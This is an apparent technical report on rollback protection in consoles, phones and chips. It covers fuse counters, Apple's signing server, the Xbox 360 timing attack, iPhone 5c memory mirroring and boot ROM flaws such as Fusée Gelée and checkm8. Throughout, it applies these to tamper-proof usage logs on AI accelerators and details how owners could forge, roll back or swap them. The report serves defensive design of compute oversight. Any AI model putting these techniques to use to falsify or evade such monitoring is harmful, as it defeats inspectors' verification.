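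Alternative systems have solved the problem by using bootloader files with the same number as the phone. The European owner let the official update burn the fuse, then installed a version of /e/OS whose bootloader files also had the number 1, and the phone started. According to danielspringer.at's *Firmware archive*, a phone at 1 accepts any package at 1, but a package at 0 will leave it unable to start.

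"Paused" therefore describes OnePlus's downgrade policy reasonably well, but not the state of the phones. Owners who took it to mean that their old packages would work again could have destroyed their phones. On July 24, 2026, Notebookcheck's *OnePlus tightens ColorOS bootloader unlock policy* still described the block as permanent.

By then, OnePlus was leaving the United States and Europe and winding down OxygenOS, according to *It's official* (Jonnalagadda, 2026). *Are OnePlus Phones Still Safe To Use?* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company plans to support existing phones. Owners outside Asia will depend on that support for new bootloaders, because volunteers who write alternative Android systems cannot sign bootloaders for them. In China, meanwhile, the company was tightening its control through its servers. Notebookcheck reports that owners there must now verify their identity and face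 to unlock a bootloader, and that an unused approval expires after 14 days.

Xiaomi had made a similar mistake years earlier. According to DroidWin, the company added rollback protection to a test version of its system without telling users, and some disabled their phones by downgrading. Only people with an account authorised by Xiaomi could restore the phones.

### Apple's permission for each installation

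An Apple server stops iPhone owners from returning to an old iOS version. People often say that iPhones burn a fuse for each iOS release, as the Switch does for many of its updates, but Apple's platform security guide does not support this. The fuses it describes hold a secret key unique to each chip, which the phone uses to encrypt its data, and they don't count anything. In newer chips, the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, generates this key in the factory and writes it to the fuses itself, so that Apple never learns it.

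When someone installs or restores iOS, the phone sends Apple's server its chip's unique identifier, a nonce (a random number used once) and a hash of each part of the new system. The server checks whether Apple still permits these parts and, if so, signs the hashes together with the chip's identifier. At every start-up, the phone checks that the signature matches its own identifier and the software in its storage, without contacting Apple.

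Suppose Apple stops approving version 5 after releasing version 6. A phone already running version 5 can keep running it, but nobody can install it again. Copying an approval from another phone fails because the two phones have different identifiers. Reusing an old approval from the same phone fails because the phone generates a new nonce for each installation.

On early iPhones, owners saved the server's signed replies while Apple was still approving a version, then used them months later to reinstall it. Apple closed this gap in 2011 by adding the nonce in iOS 5. The protection fails if an owner can force the phone to repeat an old nonce, because the owner can then reuse the reply signed for it. It also depends on the boot ROM, where a flaw such as checkm8 lets owners of some older iPhones bypass the signature check.

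Apple does use local counters for data that change too often for a server to approve every change. The Secure Enclave has its own secure storage, which in devices released since autumn 2020 includes a small counter of failed passcode attempts. When the count reaches its limit, the storage chip erases a secret needed to unlock the phone's data. The Secure Enclave also uses this storage to invalidate old data after certain events, such as a new passcode or the removal of a payment card. Restoring an earlier copy of the phone's ordinary memory does not make the old data valid again.

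Macs with Apple processors have a mechanism even closer to a log counter. Each Mac has a signed file of start-up security settings, which includes a hash of a random value held in secure storage. Whenever the settings change, the Mac replaces the value and signs the file again, so an older copy no longer matches. During a software update, the Mac temporarily accepts two values so it can fall back if the update fails.

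The same method could work for a usage log. Replacing a random value does not use up any fuses, so the chip could do it every minute for years. But unlike a count, the value would not show an inspector how many times the log had changed. The method also fails if the owner can write an old value back into the storage chip.

### Offline use, stranded devices and stolen keys

Each approach leaves a different record in a different place, which affects what the vendor can change later.

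| Mechanism | Where the record is | What moves it forward | Can the vendor reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm's fuses | Inside the processor | Newer firmware that has started | No |
| Android's rollback index | Protected, rewritable storage | A newer accepted system | In principle, with the storage key |
| Apple's approvals | Apple's server | Apple's decision to stop signing | Yes, by signing the version again |

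Fuses work best for a device that never goes online. Even after years offline, it will still reject firmware below its floor. But an owner who refuses updates keeps the old floor, whereas Apple's decision to stop signing a version immediately affects every iPhone, updated or not. For an accelerator log, a server that stored the latest count could reject an older copy as soon as the chip reported in. The server would not detect old copies restored between reports. A data centre that has to stay isolated for security reasons would need either a local counter or regular visits by inspectors.

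The server approach is less likely to leave a device unusable by accident. If Apple refuses to approve an old version, the owner can install a current one. On a OnePlus phone, the owner learns that the firmware is too old only after it has replaced the working version. An installer could read the fuses first and refuse to install old firmware, but that would not help someone using unofficial tools. For accelerators, this suggests checking that a new image meets the minimum allowed version before deleting the old one, especially when an operator updates thousands of chips at once.

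Apple's method makes owners more dependent on the vendor. If Apple's server shut down, iPhones would keep starting but nobody could reinstall their software. A OnePlus owner can install any package at or above the floor without OnePlus's approval. Accelerator buyers would probably worry about this dependence too, particularly in a country that expects the vendor's government to order the vendor to withhold approvals. Fuses also leave the vendor some control, since OnePlus raised its floor through an ordinary update long after customers had bought their phones.

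A stolen signing key defeats a version floor, because the thief can give harmful firmware any version number. With the signing key for a Qualcomm phone, a thief could sign firmware numbered above the floor and distribute it to any phone of that model. If the maker raised the floor, the thief could pick a higher number. The firmware could also burn all the remaining version fuses. The maker would then have to give every genuine release the highest number, and the floor could no longer separate good releases from bad ones. The maker's best remedy would be to retire the key, if the chip has fuses for doing so and a spare key to replace it.

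Apple's signing system has to answer requests from around the world, which gives intruders more opportunities to reach it than a key kept offline. But an intruder who could submit requests without copying the key would need a separate approval for each chip and each installation, and Apple could stop this by shutting the intruder out. An approval that Apple grants by mistake also works on only one phone, while a faulty build that OnePlus signs by mistake works on every phone of that model until the floor rises above it. These limits disappear if a thief copies Apple's key, because the thief can then approve any software for any phone.

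In an accelerator, a stolen signing key would let the owner write false logs that match the counter, just as flawed old firmware would.

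## Protecting the count itself: blocked burns, forged version numbers and swapped chips

A rollback check compares the fuse count with a number stored alongside the firmware or the log. If an owner can falsify either one, the check can run as designed and still accept an old copy. Attackers have done this by stopping fuses from burning, forging the stored number, restoring old memory and replacing chips, none of which requires the vendor's signing key.

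### Stopping the burn

On the Xbox 360, a regulator on the main board supplies the voltage for burning fuses, and a tiny resistor helps switch that regulator on. Free60 describes how owners removed the resistor. The processor could still send the command to burn a fuse, but the fuse stayed at 0.

Blocking the burn let the owner go back to the old firmware, but not run the new one. Suppose the lockdown counter stands at four and the owner installs an update that should raise it to five. The update writes a five into flash memory, but the burn fails and the fuse count stays at four. Because the numbers don't match, the new version won't start, though a copy of flash memory saved before the update still will. Free60's 2007 page *Timing Attack* reproduces a discussion in which one participant suggested a switch to disconnect the resistor only during updates. A hacker called tmbinc replied that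 this wouldn't help, because the console detects whether the fuse has burned, not whether the resistor is there.

The next update could therefore leave the console unusable until the owner restored the saved copy or refitted the resistor. With a later update, called NXE, a console without the resistor stopped with a system error. According to Free60, refitting the resistor usually cleared the error, presumably because the console could then finish the burn. Some owners of a later, slimmer model reported no error until the console tried to update.

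Owners of early Switch consoles kept the old fuse count while running new firmware by preventing Nintendo's bootloader, which burns the fuses, from running. A setting called AutoRCM forces the console into its recovery mode at every start, where a flaw in the boot ROM lets owners load their own code. That code starts the system instead, so the Switch never burns its fuses, according to the guide switch.hacks.guide. Blocking the voltage needed for a burn would only have stopped the console from starting, because Nintendo's bootloader resets the console after a burn and checks the fuses again.

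AutoRCM made the console less convenient to use and required permanent care. suchmememanyskill, who wrote another guide, warns that the console no longer starts normally and that a completely flat battery needs an hour or two of charging before the console will start at all. Nintendo's own updater turns AutoRCM off, so the next start would burn every missing fuse at once. GameBrew, a site for unofficial software, therefore tells users of one unofficial updater never to use the official one again. The controller that reads game cards also has its own firmware, which newer system versions update. An owner who wanted to go back below version 4.0.0 with a working card reader had to block that update at every start.

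One-way fuses gave Nintendo an advantage because a single run of its bootloader was enough to burn them, so the console's owner had to avoid the burn every time for years.

A device called the IP Box prevented a count from updating without touching any fuse circuit. It guessed the PIN of a locked iPhone by trying every combination over a USB cable. The security firm MDSec bought one for £200 and found that it worked even on phones set to erase themselves after ten wrong guesses (*Apple iOS Hardware Assisted Screenlock Bruteforce*, 2015). After each wrong guess, the box cut the phone's power before the phone could subtract one from its count of remaining guesses (Schneier, *Brute-Forcing iPhone PINs*).

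The phone evidently tested the PIN first and recorded the failure afterwards. Recording the attempt before testing it would have defeated the IP Box, and a usage counter needs the same order. If an accelerator burns one fuse at the end of each 100-hour block of computing, an owner who cuts the power after 99 hours keeps those hours off the count. If it burns the fuse before the block begins, the owner only loses the remaining hours by cutting the power. However, honest operators would also lose part of a block in every crash. The chip could save its progress in ordinary memory and resume, but then the owner could restore an earlier copy of that memory and use the same block twice.

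A chip should also read the fuse after burning it and stop if the fuse has not changed. Generating the burning voltage inside the chip would help too, because the owner would have no separate supply on the board to cut, although they could still interfere with the main supply. NVIDIA's bootloader starts the device even when a burn fails, and passes the outcome to the operating system as a status such as "updated" or "failed". That status is useful to an operator who wants the fuse to burn, but if the operator doesn't, the chip would have to include it in a signed attestation that goes to someone else.

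A lock fuse can freeze a counter. In *Xavier store custom key in odm_reserved Fuses*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a support reply describes groups of fuses that a device maker can keep burning until it burns a separate lock fuse. An owner who could burn such a lock on a log counter would permanently fix the count at its present value. The counter should have no lock, or the chip should stop working when the counter is locked, just as it should when the counter is full.

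Before the operating system takes over, NVIDIA's bootloader can also block all fuse burning until the next restart, so that malicious software can't raise the count. A log counter that advances only at start-up could use this protection, but one that advances during a month-long training run would need fuses to stay burnable, so the chip's security hardware would have to control burning throughout the run.

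A blocked burn leaves a recognisable mismatch. A Switch running version 21.0.0 with only 11 burnt fuses cannot have gone through Nintendo's normal start-up, which would have raised the count to 22. An accelerator would show a similar mismatch if its log recorded 900 hours of work but its counter had advanced by only 300 hours' worth. Bad solder joints and other faults can apparently also stop a fuse from burning, so a mismatch on a single chip is a reason to inspect it but doesn't prove cheating. The same mismatch on hundreds of chips would be much harder to explain as an accident.

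### Forging the number that the fuses are compared with

In 2007, Xbox 360 owners found a way to forge the number that the console compares with its lockdown counter. They wanted to return to one of the two system versions with the serious hypervisor flaw. Each console protected its stored number with its own secret key, and *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012) describes the result as a chicken-and-egg problem. An owner with the key could go back to a flawed version, but could read the key only if the console was already running one.

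In the summer of 2007, hackers discovered an easier route, a manufacturing mode that let them bypass the fuses. The console entered this mode when a block of data that pairs the software with the console was blank. Microsoft soon closed the route with an update that made the console's key necessary to decrypt a later part of the boot software.

The hackers then took an old base version of the system and changed its stored number to match the console's current fuse count. The fuse check would pass, but a second check would fail. In that check, the console uses its key to compute a 16-byte keyed hash from data that include the number, then compares it with a hash stored in flash memory. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, that Microsoft's signature did not cover the hash in flash. Owners could therefore overwrite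 it, but they did not know the correct value.

Guessing all 16 bytes at once is hopeless. There are 2^128 possible values, and each guess took about two seconds because the attacker had to rewrite part of the flash memory and try again. Trying half of them would take around 10^31 years.

An attacker could guess the bytes one at a time because the console compared the two values byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. Free60 reports that the failure came about 2,200 microseconds later when a byte was correct. The attacker could therefore try the 256 possible values of the first byte, keep the one that delayed the failure, and go on to the second byte.

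The number of guesses for each byte now added up, where before it had multiplied:

- Guessing all the bytes together takes up to 256^16 = 2^128 attempts.
- Guessing them one after another takes up to 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts.

On average, the attacker needs about half of the 4,096 guesses. At two seconds each, 2,048 guesses take 68 minutes, close to the 70 minutes that Free60 gives as the usual time. A hacker called arnezami found the leak, and another, robinsod, built the equipment to measure it.

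That hour or so of guessing defeated the lockdown counter on that console for as long as its bootloader stayed the same. With the right value, the old system started, and its flaw let the owner read the console's key. The owner could then install the newest version and return to the old one at will, because the key let them compute the correct value directly.

Arnezami pointed out that Microsoft could not fix this by correcting the comparison in the next system update, because the faulty comparison was in an old bootloader with a valid signature, which owners could reinstall. Tmbinc answered that Microsoft could release a corrected bootloader and burn a fuse in the separate bootloader counter, which would stop the old one from starting. Arnezami came to agree, because Microsoft's signature covers the number that is compared with that counter.

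Microsoft took some time to both replace the bootloader and burn a fuse for it on consoles already sold. An update in autumn 2007 burned only the routine lockdown fuse and left the bootloader unchanged, so the timing attack still worked. New consoles of a revision called Falcon left the factory with a corrected bootloader, but DeBusschere and McCambridge write that a further small exploit let consoles up to the summer of 2009 run the attack. The 8000-series updates did both, which probably ended the attack.

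A simple fix for the flaw is to compare all 16 bytes every time and return the result only at the end, so that a wrong first byte takes as long to reject as a wrong last one. Adding a delay after each failure helps much less. With a one-minute delay, an average attack on the Xbox 360 would still have finished in about 34 hours.

This attack matters for accelerators because the tag that authenticates a usage log is the same kind of value. An owner who can guess the tag can attach the current count to a false log. The forged tag is identical to the one the chip would have computed, so examining it afterwards reveals nothing. Thousands of failed starts within a few hours would reveal the attack while it was under way, if the chip could record them somewhere the owner could not erase. After that, only the content of the log could reveal the forgery. A log that contains a single day's work must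 be missing entries if the counter has advanced forty times, but a careful owner would invent entries to fill the gap.

### Putting old memory back

Some devices have no protected count to compare with, so restoring an old copy of their memory also restores the old count. The iPhone 5c is the best-documented case. In December 2015 the FBI recovered one from a terrorist suspect and could not unlock it. Several technology experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring it after every few wrong guesses, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters in March 2016 that this did not work. Six months later, *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that the method did work, using parts that cost less than 100 dollars. The work took him four months, according to AppleInsider, which cited a BBC report.

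The phone combined the owner's passcode with a secret key in its processor, so an attacker had to make every guess on the phone itself. After five wrong guesses, the phone imposed waits that rose from a few seconds to an hour, and the owner could set it to erase everything after ten. But the phone stored the count of wrong guesses in its flash memory, a separate chip on the board.

Skorobogatov removed that chip, reconnected it through a socket, and copied its contents. He then entered six wrong passcodes, switched the phone off, and restored the parts of the memory that had changed. When he put the chip back, the phone allowed six more guesses. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, so finding the right one takes at most 1,667 rounds.

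He later made full clones of the chip, so he could restore one while using another. In the 2018 poster *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack*, Skorobogatov and Kuhn estimated what further automation would save.

| Method | Time for six guesses | All four-digit passcodes | All six-digit passcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the original chip | 90 seconds | About 40 hours | The chip would probably wear out first |
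| Alternating between clones | 45 seconds | About 20 hours | About 3 months |
| Emulated chip and automatic typing (estimate) | Not given | About 10 hours | Less than 2 months |

Strong glue held the memory chip to the board, and the wires added to reconnect it disturbed its power and signals, which corrupted its contents. The chip's commands were also undocumented, and the phone would not start from a straightforward copy of the data. Skorobogatov found that the processor also reads hidden pages, using commands sent in very fast bursts within slower traffic. Once he had copied those pages, the clone worked exactly like the original, and the secrecy was no longer an obstacle to making more copies.

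A memory chip from another iPhone 5c did not work, because its data was tied to a processor with a different built-in key. Apple's design therefore allowed the phone to detect data from another phone, but not an older copy of its own data.

This is the closest case in the record to rolling back a usage log. If an accelerator kept both its log and its count in flash memory, the owner could restore earlier copies of both, and they would still match. This would also take far less work than the attack on the phone. A passcode attacker may need 1,667 restorations, enough to raise concerns about chip wear, while an owner who wants to erase one month's training needs only one. The owner could easily pass off a few minutes of downtime a month as maintenance.

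To prevent this, designers can keep the count inside the processor or in a memory chip that protects it. Skorobogatov recommends challenge-response authentication, in which the processor sends a nonce that the memory chip must include in an authenticated reply, so replaying an old reply fails. That protects the connection, but the memory chip must also block attempts to replace a newer count with an older one. Otherwise, the owner could restore the old count and the chip would send it in a valid reply. Apple's newer phones keep the passcode count in separate secure storage for this reason. The 2018 poster reports that the iPhone 7 uses a faster serial connection, so copying would require special equipment. This makes copying harder but doesn't help the processor recognise an old copy.

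Restored memory leaves few signs on the device. Skorobogatov had to cut into the phone's case and metal shielding, which an inspector would notice. Wear on the memory chip is a less reliable sign of tampering. Restoring the original chip repeatedly rewrites the same places, but he found that about half the chips from broken phones had failed in particular blocks anyway, apparently because of a fault in Apple's software. Using clones leaves the original chip untouched. The clearest sign is a conflict with an earlier report kept outside the device. If an accelerator reports a total of 500 hours one week and 300 the next, anyone who kept the first report knows that the second is false.

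### The identity of a replacement part

An owner who replaces the chip that holds the count gets a different count, and every fuse on the new chip is genuine. Whether this helps depends on what else in the device is tied to the old chip.

The Xbox 360 ties much of the console to its processor. The processor holds the console's secret key as well as both fuse counters, so an owner who fits one with a lower count can't use the old console's flash contents with it. The disc drive also shares a secret with the original processor. An owner who supplies flash contents and a drive that match the replacement processor has in effect put a second console, with its own update history, in the first one's case.

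Replacing a phone's motherboard can also replace its fuse record. When a OnePlus 13 owner had to replace the motherboard after a failed downgrade, the new board would have come with its own processor and fuses. Its version floor would be the last one recorded in those fuses, which may well be lower than the old board's.

If a console keeps its version record in a small controller chip next to the processor, an owner can replace the record by swapping that chip, without replacing the processor, unless the processor can recognise the original chip. DeBusschere and McCambridge note that the PlayStation 3 has no version fuses and was easier to downgrade than the Xbox 360.

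Microsoft tried to tie each Xbox 360's disc drive to its processor with a secret key, which the two shared and used to encrypt the anti-piracy data they exchanged. One early drive model stored the key unencrypted in a separate memory chip. Owners copied the key and loaded the drive with firmware that accepted pirated discs, and the processor still accepted the drive. When Microsoft introduced a drive with better-protected firmware, owners found a way to extract its key. They then bought one of the older drives and gave it the newer drive's key and model name.

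Harrison and colleagues follow this contest through several more versions. Near the end, owners who had broken into the processor read the drive key from it and fitted a replacement controller chip that accepted modified firmware. The swaps stopped only when Microsoft sold consoles in which the key could not be extracted from either the processor or the drive. Until then, the processor identified the drive by its key, so anyone who had the key could put it in a different chip.

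| Replacement part | What it brings with it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 processor | Its own key and fuse counts | It cannot decrypt the old console's data |
| Xbox 360 drive controller | Any drive key the owner loads | It works if the key is right |
| iPhone 5c memory from another phone | That phone's data and serial number | The phone does not start |
| iPhone 5c memory, full clone | The same phone's earlier state | The phone works normally |

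In his failed swap, Skorobogatov could restore the phone to factory settings with the other phone's memory chip in place. The phone then had a different serial number, which had come with the chip, and it failed Apple's activation step, probably for that reason. Apple's activation check appears to have caught a swap that the phone alone had not blocked.

A designer could put the log counter in a small security chip next to the accelerator, since such chips already exist, but the link between the two would need protection. In their survey, Harrison and colleagues describe an attack on one such chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which many computers use to record what software they have started. Researchers reset the TPM without resetting the main processor, then fed the TPM false records. According to the survey, this worked because a TPM does not check which device is sending it instructions.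 A separate log counter would have the same weakness unless the accelerator and the security chip authenticated each other, using keys that never left either chip, and protected every message between them.

An owner can still replace a whole accelerator, even if its parts are perfectly linked to one another. Suppose an inspector expects 1,000 chips. The owner removes 100 that have done forbidden work and installs 100 unused ones, and every counter in the building is then accurate. The removed chips can keep working elsewhere. To catch this, the inspector needs a register of individual chips, each identified by a key generated inside it, and an explanation for every chip that disappears. Operators replace failed hardware all the time, so a claim that a missing chip broke will often be true. The inspector could require operators to hand over broken chips, or at least to show them.

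Strict pairing of parts also makes legitimate repairs harder. Harrison and colleagues say that phone makers have tried to authenticate replacement components but that right-to-repair laws hinder them. Accelerator makers could avoid much of this conflict by pairing only the parts that hold the log and the counter. Operators could then still replace power supplies, cooling and other ordinary components.

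### Altering or reading the fuses

None of the console and phone downgrades described so far reversed a burnt fuse. According to the support reply on NVIDIA's forum, no fuse bit can return to 0 after it has been set to 1. That limit applies to the chip's own programming circuit. A laboratory might still be able to open the chip and alter its wiring, a possibility MITRE leaves open for an attacker with expensive equipment.

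Console makers could ignore such laboratories. According to Harrison and colleagues, when Microsoft designed the Xbox One, it did not worry about attacks inside the chip because they would cost more than several video games. The survey treats these attacks as a realistic threat when the adversary is a state, and the owner of a large AI cluster could be a state or have a state's help.

A laboratory that wanted to lower a log counter would have to alter one or more fuses for each step down without damaging the rest of the chip, and repeat this on every other chip. This attack would be easier to detect than any other in this section, because a genuine fuse counter never goes down. One earlier signed report with a higher count would prove tampering.

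Reading fuses is probably more useful to the owner than changing them. The fuses that hold the count contain no secret, but others may hold the key that authenticates the log. With that key, an owner could write false logs that matched the true count, without changing any fuse. Harrison and colleagues list microprobing, which places fine needles on a chip's internal wires, and photon emission microscopy, which observes the faint light from its transistors, among the ways to tamper with or study a chip internally. Such attacks can reveal data inside a chip. The key also passes through other circuits whenever the chip uses it, so a laboratory might not need to read the fuses themselves.

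The damage depends heavily on how many chips share the key. If a whole product line used the same key, the owner could destroy one chip to read it and then forge logs for all the others. If each chip has its own key, as in the Xbox 360 and the iPhone, the laboratory has to repeat the work on every chip whose log the owner wants to falsify, and each chip has to still work afterwards. The forged logs would still look genuine, so an inspector would have to rely on physical signs, such as an opened package or a chip that was missing for several weeks, or on measurements from outside the chip, such as electricity use too high for the work in the log.

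## Flaws in the boot ROM and in the newest firmware

An owner can reach a chip's keys without a laboratory if the chip's start-up code has a flaw. A fuse works only if some code reads it, compares it with a version number and halts the device, so an owner who can run a program before that code can skip the comparison. ReSwitched listed this as one of two ways past the Nintendo Switch's fuses and called both hard problems, but a member of the group had solved this one by 2018.

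### An unchecked length in the Switch's recovery mode

The Switch's Tegra processor has a recovery mode in which it takes commands from a computer over USB. Manufacturers use this mode to load a device's first software and to restore a device whose memory is corrupt. The boot ROM enters it when it finds no valid bootloader or when the owner forces it to. In this mode the boot ROM accepts only signed commands, but *Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) describes a flaw, Fusée Gelée, that let the owner take control before the signature check.

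A computer can ask any USB device for its status, and the correct answer is two bytes long. The request also states the maximum length the computer will accept. For three types of request, the boot ROM mistakenly used that maximum as the length of its answer. A computer could ask for up to 65,535 bytes, far more than the answer's buffer could hold. The excess overwrote the stack, the part of memory where a processor records which instruction to return to after finishing a task. Most of the copied bytes were the owner's unsigned data, which the boot ROM had already loaded into the memory next to the stack. The owner could therefore make the processor "return" to their own program.

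Larger programs usually have defences against this kind of error, such as preventing code from running in memory meant for data. The Tegra boot ROM had none of these, apparently to keep it simple and save space.

The owner's program ran before the first bootloader had read the fuses. It did not change the fuse count, and Nintendo's bootloader for version 9.0.0 would still have halted on a console with 22 burnt fuses, because it allows only 11. But the owner's program never had to start that bootloader. It also ran before the chip locked access to its secrets, so it could read the keys in the fuses.

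Until then, an owner's options had depended on the console's firmware version. ReSwitched had confirmed full access to the system only up to version 4.1.0, and had advised people with newer firmware to wait or buy an older console. An update could fix the earlier flaws, and the fuses then stopped the owner from reinstalling the older firmware. Fusée Gelée worked on any firmware version, including the newest.

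### Why Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had sold

Temkin believed that the flaw affected all Tegra chips released before the T186, including chips that NVIDIA used in products other than the Switch. The fix was simply to limit the length of the answer. NVIDIA could make this change without redesigning the chip, because some of the fuses hold small patches that change how the boot ROM behaves.

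The patch fuses could not be changed on consoles already sold, because the manufacturer burns a production fuse at the factory that blocks further access to them. Temkin therefore could not propose a repair for these consoles. For new ones, the manufacturer could add the patch before burning the production fuse, or NVIDIA could correct the boot ROM in its next chip. Only early Switch consoles have the flaw, so later ones evidently left the factory with one of these corrections.

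Locking the patch fuses prevents anyone who gains enough control of the chip from using them to permanently alter the code on which every later check depends. A chip could instead accept only new patches signed by the manufacturer, but it would need more code to check the signatures, and that code could also have flaws.

Patching after sale also works less well when the owner is the adversary. Many Switch owners wanted Fusée Gelée to keep working and would have refused an update that removed it. An accelerator's owner might refuse a patch too, unless someone outside the data centre rejected logs from unpatched chips. Even if every owner installed the patch, it would not secure a chip whose keys the owner had already read.

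### checkm8 and the separate processor it did not break

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones. According to *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), an article by the security firm Trail of Bits, George Hotz found the previous such flaw in 2010, in the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4.

The flaw affects Apple's A5 to A11 chips, according to Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws. These chips are in every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and in some iPads, watches and other devices. The boot ROM keeps using memory after releasing it for reuse, so an attacker can fill that memory with their own data. The attack needs a cable to a computer and works only in Apple's recovery mode for installing firmware. Hatleback and colleagues say that replacing the device is the only sure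 remedy.

The flaw is permanent, but the effects of each attack last only until the phone restarts. The headline of Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* doesn't make this distinction. In iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*, the exploit's developer explains that nobody can write new code into the boot ROM, so the added code has to sit in a small area of working memory, which is erased when the phone restarts. An owner who uses checkm8 to run software that Apple hasn't approved must connect the phone to a computer and repeat the attack every time the phone starts.

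This inconvenience would do little to protect a usage log. Accelerators in a data centre can run for weeks between restarts, and their operator could leave the necessary equipment attached to every server. The operator might also need to run the attack only once per chip, to copy the key that authenticates the log.

checkm8 did not give up that kind of key on newer phones. iMore reports that it does not compromise the Secure Enclave, the separate security processor in Apple's chips from the A7 onward. An attacker without the PIN or fingerprint still can't read the data it protects, according to Hatleback and colleagues. On the Tegra, by contrast, one flaw exposed both the start-up process and the secrets in the fuses.

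An accelerator could likewise keep its log counter and the log's key in a separate security processor, so that taking over the main processor would not reveal the key to the owner. But the security processor would also have to measure the work independently. If it relied on the main processor's firmware for that measurement, an owner who controlled the firmware could report 300 hours of computing when the true figure was 900. The security processor would then authenticate the false figure and attach the correct counter value to it.

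### Phone flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

Boot ROM flaws have continued to appear in phones. 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* describes usbliter8, an exploit that the group Paradigm Shift published after coordinating with Apple. It combines a hardware bug in the USB controller with a mistake in how the boot ROM configures the chip. The A13 has a defence that authenticates the return addresses on the stack, the kind of data that Fusée Gelée overwrote. The researchers got around this defence by a more complicated route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*.

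Hotz's flaw, checkm8 and usbliter8 together cover every generation of iPhone from the 3GS of 2009 to the phones Apple launched with the A13 in 2019. A design with an ordinary boot ROM should therefore get little credit for having no known flaws when it goes on sale. The A14 and its successors, however, appear to configure the relevant memory protection correctly, which closes the route that usbliter8 takes. Paradigm Shift found no direct compromise of the Secure Enclave, but it warned that control of the boot ROM could open other ways to attack.

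Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) reports a boot ROM flaw in seven series of Qualcomm chips that lets someone with physical access bypass secure boot. Kozlov and Anufrienko (2026), who found the flaw, trace it in their slides to a faulty size check in the code that receives data in emergency download mode, the mode in which OnePlus phones ended up after failed downgrades. The check combined two conditions with "and" instead of "or", so a large enough value passed it and let the researchers write to memory of their choice. On an affected chip, checks on the signature and version number of an official repair program no longer limit what an owner can load.

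Startmag's *A hole in Qualcomm chips opens the door to hackers* points out that the seven series are mostly old. They do not include the processors in the OnePlus phones that lost the ability to downgrade in January. Kaspersky says that other Qualcomm chips may be affected. An anonymous poster, relayed by OffSeq (2026), a site that tracks security flaws, claims to have confirmed the flaw in a flagship chip from 2022 as well, but the evidence falls short of confirmation. The poster reports running a repair program without authorisation but could not read the phone's storage with it, and no one else appears to have repeated the test.

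Kaspersky ICS CERT advises users to control who can physically reach their devices. This is sensible advice for someone worried about thieves or spies, but it can't help a vendor whose adversary owns the device. Published severity scores can also mislead anyone judging a log counter, because they treat the need for physical access as a barrier. OffSeq's page gives the Qualcomm flaw a medium score of 6.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs physical access, which an accelerator's owner has from the first day.

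Some press reports treated two separate findings about MediaTek, Qualcomm's main competitor, as one. In the first, researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, used an electromagnetic glitch to attack the boot ROM of a recent MediaTek chip. Ledger explained that they turned to the hardware because MediaTek had fixed earlier flaws in its start-up code in newer chips and nobody had published an equivalent flaw since. The second finding is a flaw elsewhere in MediaTek's start-up software. MediaTek gave phone makers the fixes on January 5, 2026, according to Android Authority.

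The version floor becomes useful again when the flaw is in a bootloader that the vendor can replace. In March 2026, Android Authority's *New Qualcomm exploit chain brings bootloader unlocking freedom to Android flagships* (2026) reported that Qualcomm's bootloader for recent phones loaded one component without verifying who had made it. Owners combined this flaw with two others to unlock several Xiaomi phones. Qualcomm said it had sent fixes to phone makers that month. Once a phone has the corrected bootloader, its maker can burn a fuse to make the phone reject the flawed one. Most of the instructions in circulation therefore told owners to go offline and not update.

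| Flaw | Chips | Where it is | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusée Gelée | NVIDIA Tegra before the T186 | Boot ROM, recovery mode | None |
| checkm8 | Apple A5 to A11 | Boot ROM, recovery mode | None |
| usbliter8 | Apple A12 and A13 | Boot ROM, recovery mode | None |
| Flaw found by Kaspersky | Seven Qualcomm series | Boot ROM, recovery mode | None listed |
| Unverified component | Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | Later bootloader | Update, then a fuse |

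All four boot ROM flaws in the table involve a recovery mode, probably because that is when a boot ROM has to process complicated input from whatever the owner plugs in. During a normal start, it mostly reads a bootloader from storage in a fixed format. Removing recovery mode would remove the part of the code that has failed most often, but it would not make a chip safe. The attack on the Xbox One used a glitch to defeat the boot ROM without using recovery mode.

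### Bad Update: a flaw in the last version

A version floor only excludes versions older than the current one. If the newest version has a flaw, the owner can install every update, burn every fuse and still take control of the device.

An exploit for the Xbox 360's newest firmware became public in February 2025. According to Free60's *Bad Update Hack*, it runs unsigned code on any model with system version 17559, which Microsoft released in November 2019 and had not replaced by October 2025. The exploit needs no added hardware. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, the discoverer's account, says it can also work on every earlier version with small adjustments. Since all these versions are vulnerable, no fuse that Microsoft burned to block older firmware could have kept the flaw out.

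The console's hypervisor had a very good record. According to icode4.coffee, it had only one earlier known software bug, which a compiler had probably caused. Other software can make only a limited set of requests to the hypervisor, called system calls. There were 65 at launch and 120 by the end. The discoverer examined them and found that they checked their input thoroughly.

The flaw is reached through small programs, signed by Microsoft, that the hypervisor runs to perform single tasks during updates. The discoverer collected about 85 update packages from the internet and extracted about 25 of these programs. They typically carry no version check, so an owner can run almost any of them on any system version. One of them replaces the second bootloader, and it decompresses data in a temporary working area to do this.

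The Xbox 360 has two kinds of encrypted memory, but it detects changes in only one, which comes in blocks of 64 kilobytes. The working area for decompression needed two 32-kilobyte spaces plus a little room for bookkeeping. This was just too large for one block, so Microsoft's program put it in the memory without change detection. The owner's code could then alter the bookkeeping during decompression and redirect the output over part of the hypervisor. A slightly smaller working area would have prevented this form of the attack.

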